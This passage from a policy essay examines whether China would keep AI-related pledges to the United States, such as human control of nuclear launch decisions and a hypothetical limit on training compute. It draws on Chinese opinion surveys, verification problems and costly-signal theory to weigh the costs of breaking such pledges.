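| World AI Cooperation Organization, proposed 2025 | State | Action | Moderate | Yes, if it never opens | Prominent |
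| Zhipu's Seoul commitments, 2024 | Company | Action and restraint | High for publication, lower for restraint | Yes for publication, seldom for restraint | Slight |
| Industry alliance commitments, 2024 | Companies | Action | Moderate | Seldom | Mainly specialist |
| AI Dialogue, September 2026 | State | Talk | High on timing only | Yes, unless meetings are secret | One point in a summit summary |
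| AI incident channel, September 2026 | State | Action | Low | Yes if it never opens, seldom if China withholds a warning | One point in a summit summary |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | State, by Bessent's account | Restraint | Low | Very unlikely | Only Xi's general remark in the official account |

Pledges about meetings and institutions are the easiest to check, because foreigners can see whether a dialogue has a date or an organisation has an office. Promises of restraint matter more for safety but are harder to check, because they concern software inside military systems or companies' own decisions about risk. A satellite that can photograph a missile shelter on a reef can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation. Even a spy who obtained the software might not learn how officers would use it in a crisis.

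A failure to publish is easier to see, which is why Zhipu's missed deadline is one of the few clear breaches so far. Foreign researchers can also test a Chinese model once a company releases it, particularly if anyone can download it. If they found that the model would help with a cyberattack, they could not tell from this alone whether the company had skipped its safety tests or had run them and ignored the results.

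Publicity at home is hardest to judge for the 2026 pledges. On 26 September Xinhua issued an English-language bulletin about the AI dialogue, headed *Urgent* (2026), for readers abroad. Chinese readers could learn about the dialogue and the incident channel from Caixin, a private business outlet. State television normally covers Xi's summits heavily, so many more people probably heard that he had discussed AI with Trump, but they would have had to pay close attention to notice the promises. AI came seventh in the official list of eight results from Washington, between drug enforcement and the loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo.

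Li Qiang launched the Action Plan and the proposed organisation at a large conference in Shanghai, and they received more attention because they show China leading the world. Citizens who followed that coverage would have learned a good deal about what China wants other countries to do, but very little about anything it had agreed not to build.

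## What breaking an AI pledge would cost leaders in Beijing

Xi Jinping has publicly agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but he has never promised to limit how powerful Chinese AI models become. Suppose he announced that no Chinese developer would train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing until China and the United States had agreed on safety tests. This pledge is hypothetical but plausible. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown of AI development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The same month, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss the idea.

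Both pledges are promises of restraint, but the training limit would require China to give up far more. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in President Biden's National Security Council, calls nuclear weapons "likely a class of one", because neither government would willingly give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

### Who would find out

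If China's armed forces let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, the only traces would be software and orders inside the nuclear forces. Chinese newspapers could not report it, and citizens would probably never hear of it. The only people who knew would be the officers and engineers who had built or approved the system, and they answer to the military commission that Xi chairs.

Foreigners can see a little of what the Chinese military wants from AI in the requests for bids it publishes. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined thousands of these from 2023 and 2024. CSET's *Summary of "China's Military AI Wish List"* (2026) reports that the military was seeking AI in every domain, for functions such as command and control, intelligence and targeting. But the nuclear pledge allows AI to advise commanders, so a request for software that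 does this is not evidence of a breach.

A large training run is harder to hide. It needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and many engineers, any of whom might talk. Satellites can photograph the data centre, though they can't show what its chips are computing. A government laboratory might keep its model secret, but a company would normally want to sell what it had trained. To most Chinese citizens, the breach would then look like a better chatbot. State media could celebrate the chatbot without mentioning the limit, and censors could delete posts that mentioned it.

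More insiders would know about a breach of an AI pledge than about a breach of a nuclear one. They would include company executives, the regulators who review models before release and the local officials who supplied the power. A developer that had obeyed the limit would have a strong reason to report a rival that hadn't, although it would probably complain to a ministry rather than to the public.

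### What Chinese people think about AI

Nobody seems to have asked Chinese citizens how they would react if their government broke a promise about AI. Surveys do show how AI compares with their other worries. For *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) collected 2,000 valid online responses in July and September 2025.

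| Possible threat to China | Rated high or very high |
|---|---|
| Strategic competition with the United States | 60% |
| Technological blockade and decoupling | 44% |
| Use of AI in nuclear, chemical and biological fields | 34% |
| Uncontrolled general or superintelligent AI | 30% |

The published answers to each question add up to about 103 per cent, so these shares may be a point or two too high. Another 38 per cent of respondents considered uncontrolled AI a low or very low threat. Many people worry about dangerous AI, but more worry that other countries will keep technology from China. They could easily see a limit on AI training as one way of doing that.

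Support for regulation is stronger. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* covered 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024. Eighty-five per cent wanted the government to regulate AI, according to the version on the Alignment Forum, and 61 per cent thought AI would not be developed safely unless China and the United States cooperated, according to the version on the Effective Altruism Forum. These students are better informed than most citizens and more likely to become officials, but the survey is more than two years old.

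People who want AI to be regulated also may not want developers to stop. The Alignment Forum version cites an earlier Chinese poll in which 27 per cent supported a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, and under 6 per cent supported a pause on all research into large models. If opinion is still similar, most Chinese people would not have asked for a limit on training and would not mind if it were dropped.

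The Chinese public might even be relieved to see a limit on AI training go. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that over 85 per cent of Chinese respondents thought AI more beneficial than harmful, compared with under 45 per cent of Americans. Zilan Qian argues in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* (2026) that such polls can't distinguish enthusiasm from fear of being left behind. State enterprises laid off tens of millions of workers in the 1990s, and Qian thinks this taught many Chinese people to adopt whatever is new before it leaves them behind. Chinese politicians have long applied a similar lesson to the country, in the slogan that those who fall behind get beaten. Enthusiasm and fear both give people reason to dislike a training limit, so the audience cost of breaking one hardly depends on whether Qian is right.

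If Chaudoin's trade experiments are a guide, breaking an AI pledge would mainly bother the many citizens who have no firm opinion on how much computing a training run should use, and few of them would complain.

### A broken word or an act of defiance

Li and Chen's respondents disliked a broken promise to the United Nations mainly because it would damage China's reputation. A promise to Washington would be different, because 79 per cent of respondents in the CISS survey thought the core of American strategy was to contain China's development. Eighty-five per cent supported retaliating against American tariff increases, most often to safeguard "national dignity". So citizens who care about China's honour could see breaking a promise to Washington either as a disgrace or as standing up for the country.

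American chip controls would make the second view easier to defend. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Chinese developers had been renting time on chips abroad that they could not buy at home. If Xi later dropped a training limit, his government could say that China had agreed to restrain itself and Washington had responded by trying to cripple Chinese industry. This resembles the excuses that Han and Fu planned to test, and people would have little chance to hear anyone dispute it.

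Chinese opinion of the United States isn't uniformly hostile, though. For *Threat and Opportunity* (2026), Zeller, Sexton and Liu surveyed 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026. Although 73 per cent called the United States a threat to China's security, 71 per cent thought the two countries had common interests in global security and 68 per cent in technological innovation. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* likewise found that a majority wanted to mix cooperation with containment. But the Carter Center and Emory University, which ran the 2,506-person survey, also found support for a hard line if another trade war broke out, according to The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won't retreat from US trade war* (2026). People who support cooperation while relations are good may therefore not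 defend it during the kind of dispute in which Beijing would break its promise.

News coverage could influence which view prevails. CISS randomly assigned some of its respondents to read reports about trade with the United States before rating the United States out of 100. The average rating was 41 among those who read nothing, 48 after positive reports and 35 after negative ones. If a single short report can move opinion this much, even briefly, a government that controls most of the news can do much to prepare people for a breach. However, the experiment measured feelings about the United States and did not test whether those feelings would lead people to excuse a broken promise.

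Beijing would find it harder to present a breach of the nuclear pledge as patriotic defiance. Many people would be frightened to learn that a machine could start a nuclear war, but they would be just as frightened if Xi had never discussed the subject with Biden, so their fear would add little to the audience cost.

That cost would probably be slight for either pledge. Suppose a breach raised disapproval by 6 or 7 points, the higher of the earlier estimates, among people who knew of it. If only one adult in ten heard about the breach and recognized it as one, disapproval nationwide would rise by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

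### Who in Beijing would lose by a breach

Breaking an AI pledge would embarrass some influential people in China in front of foreign colleagues and weaken their case for further agreements. The leaders of the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's AI safety institute, include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the AI researcher Yi Zeng. All three have warned about the dangers of superhuman AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association as the result of years of positioning by well-placed "policy entrepreneurs". Fu Ying, the diplomat who delivered China's warning over Scarborough Shoal in 2012, now urges cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

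China's AI experts can advise leaders but can't remove them, and until recently they didn't have much of the leadership's attention. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, the Beijing organisation Concordia AI covered the World Internet Conference that China hosted in late 2025 and judged that experts rather than top politicians were driving discussion of the most serious risks. Xi has since taken up the subject himself, telling the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records. Officials can now quote him when they ask a company to slow down, but doing so would be much riskier if Xi himself had decided to speed up.

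Several ministries would also have something to lose. The commerce ministry has run AI talks alongside trade negotiations, so a breach could harm its other dealings with Washington. The internet regulator would gain power from a training limit that it enforced, and lose that power if the leadership let the largest companies ignore the limit. Officials in these bodies would therefore have reason to argue against a breach beforehand, but anyone who kept arguing after Xi had approved it would risk looking disloyal.

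The companies have no say in who leads the party, and they would be divided over exceeding the limit. China's strongest developers would have the most to gain from it, while companies with many foreign customers might fear bans on their products.

Foreign governments would struggle to detect any opposition that did exist, and they don't seem to rely on it. McGuire explains at length what might make China comply with an AI agreement but never mentions punishment by the party or the public.

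The earlier arithmetic can be applied to both pledges with invented figures. Suppose a breach would cost Xi 40 if it led to his punishment, and his control of the party keeps the chance of punishment after exposure down to 0.05. If the chance that a breach comes to light in China is 0.05 for the nuclear pledge and 0.6 for the training limit, the expected audience costs are

nuclear pledge: 0.05 × 0.05 × 40 = 0.1

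training limit: 0.6 × 0.05 × 40 = 1.2.

Neither audience cost would deter a leader who stood to gain 10 by breaking the pledge. The cost is twelve times larger for the training limit, but foreigners have more reason to believe the nuclear pledge because Xi would probably gain nothing by breaking it. He has purged generals for disloyalty, so he is unlikely to want anyone or anything else to decide when China uses nuclear weapons.

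### Making a pledge costly in other ways

Governments can try to make a promise believable without relying on a domestic audience. CSET set out four kinds of costly signal in a 2023 report and suggested how governments and companies could use each for AI.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only after breaking the promise | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, commitments to test models |
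| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Licensing rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly in future, whatever happens later | Continuing verification, tools that account for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset them | More interpretable models, different designs for AI systems |

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how well such signals would work if AI gave one country an overwhelming advantage. It focuses on American promises, but much of the reasoning applies to any government. Patell and Guest think tying hands would probably fail on its own, because the gains from breaking the promise could be far larger than any normal audience cost.

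Sunk costs could also fail as a signal because a government that intends to cheat may gain more from being believed than one that intends to keep its promise. Suppose that reassuring a rival is worth 10 to the honest government, because it avoids a war, and 30 to the cheat, because it also gives it time to build an unbeatable lead. Both would send a signal that cost 5, so the rival would learn nothing from it. Only the cheat would send one that cost 20, and there is no cost at which only the honest government would send the signal.

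The result changes if an honest government gains more from reassuring others than a cheat does. An honest government might value reassurance at 20 because it expects many years of trade and cooperation, while a cheat values it at 12 because it expects to be caught early. Only the honest government would then send a signal costing 15. This could be closer to China's position, since China could not ignore the rest of the world just because it had a somewhat better AI model. But the signal works only if the government would not have paid for it anyway. If China built a large testing centre to make its own AI industry more reliable, foreigners would learn little about its intentions from the spending.

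Installment costs have the same weakness when they are only payments, but verification also helps foreigners catch a breach. In the earlier example of a reputation cost, a leader would lose cooperation worth 15 if caught. If inspections raised the chance of discovery from 0.4 to 0.7, the expected loss would rise from 6 to 10.5, enough to outweigh a gain of 10 from breaking the pledge, even if nobody in China objected.

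A training limit would be easier to inspect than the nuclear pledge, because inspectors could count chips and check how data centres used them. They would still have to establish that China had no hidden data centres, and Patell and Guest expect that to require intrusive checks. McGuire says Chinese companies smuggle American chips past export controls, so an honest inventory could expose them to penalties. A company might therefore refuse inspection even if it was obeying the training limit. If the new rule on remote access pushes Chinese developers back to data centres at home, American officials may find it harder to see training runs there.

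Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising. A government could place valuable assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the government kept its promise. This would not depend on anger from voters or party elders, but both countries would have to accept the trustee and agree on what counted as a breach. Governments have little experience using escrow this way, and the deposit might have to be enormous.

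China could also write a promise into its own law. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* argues that Chinese regulators could easily adapt their existing reviews of AI services to restrict models for safety reasons. According to AI Safety in China, a revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but its *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) reports that scholars were still only proposing a comprehensive AI law in 2026. A legal limit on training would oblige officials to enforce it and give competitors somewhere to complain. It would restrain companies much more than the leadership, which could change the law or exempt a favoured laboratory.

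Targets in the government's economic plans can have more force, because they affect officials' careers. In 2010 some local governments cut off electricity to factories to meet a five-year energy-saving target. A cap on computing could work similarly, since it is also a number higher officials can check. But local officials would have to weigh it against pressure to expand the AI industry, and Beijing could drop the target from the next plan. Neither law nor planning would help much with the nuclear pledge, because outsiders can't see how the military applies its own rules.

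### Reasons to comply and reasons to cheat

Some analysts think China would keep a promise about AI because it fears the same disasters as everyone else. Singer (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's. A criminal could misuse a model from either country to attack both. Chan (2026) testified to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. If so, Beijing would give up less by accepting a limit on the most powerful models than Americans tend to assume.

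MIRI, an American research institute that warns about superintelligent AI, bases its case mostly on what Chinese leaders and scientists have said since 2017. A government that planned to cheat could easily make such statements too. Sacrifices by developers are better evidence. When the Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 per cent, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This was a real but modest sacrifice, and the model still scored far above its predecessor.

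McGuire expects China to cheat. In his view, Beijing fears falling behind the United States more than it fears terrorists with AI, and it uses safety talks to seek access to American technology. At the 2024 talks in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss shared dangers, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. He also cites Chinese military strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

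Singer gives a similar account of Geneva, but thinks China has since become more serious about safety. A former Biden official quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalled that Beijing at first refused to have the two leaders discuss AI but later agreed, partly because it saw "little downside". This fits either view of China's intentions, because a government will readily join talks when it has little to lose, and its willingness to talk is almost no evidence of whether it would obey a burdensome limit.

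McGuire thinks China could be made to comply. He wants Washington to tighten export controls until its lead is so large that Beijing fears both American AI and American retaliation. Beijing would then have more to lose from a breach, even with no Chinese audience involved. The plan also depends on detecting breaches, and McGuire says an agreement would be impossible to verify at present. He hopes superior American models would solve this problem. Tighter controls would also give Beijing a better excuse for a breach, and the further China fell behind, the more it would gain from cheating successfully.

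McGuire and Singer reject a deal in which Washington relaxes chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. They have good reasons, since the chips would improve China's military AI whether or not China kept its word. But the promise about Iran that China kept in the 1990s came with a large reward, access to American nuclear reactors. Without a comparable reward, an AI agreement would have to rely more on penalties or on China's own fear of accidents.

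Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments and compliance rules that Washington had defined alone, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026). That is a bargaining position, but it also suggests that Chinese officials would feel least guilty about breaking promises based on terms Washington had set alone. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, and proposes building on the nuclear pledge with detailed rules for assessing risk. Such rules would at least make it harder for either government to deny a breach.

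*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". A column in the Jewish World Review quotes Sheehan's warning that leaders who can't see what the other side is doing about safety will assume it is doing nothing. The column argues for mutual visibility in place of trust. If each country took precautions for its own reasons and let the other see those precautions, a breach would matter less because neither would have relied on a promise.

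### Doubts about American pledges

Beijing has similar reasons to doubt Washington. Patell and Guest question whether American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Most Americans consider U.S. leadership in AI crucial, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, so many might welcome an end to a limit on training.

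Trump has shown little enthusiasm for limits either. Before the September summit, he wrote that he would like to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). American journalists and opposition politicians would be more likely than their Chinese counterparts to expose a breach by a company, but they might never learn of one inside a classified military programme. Beijing also has to consider whether the next president would feel bound by Trump's promises.
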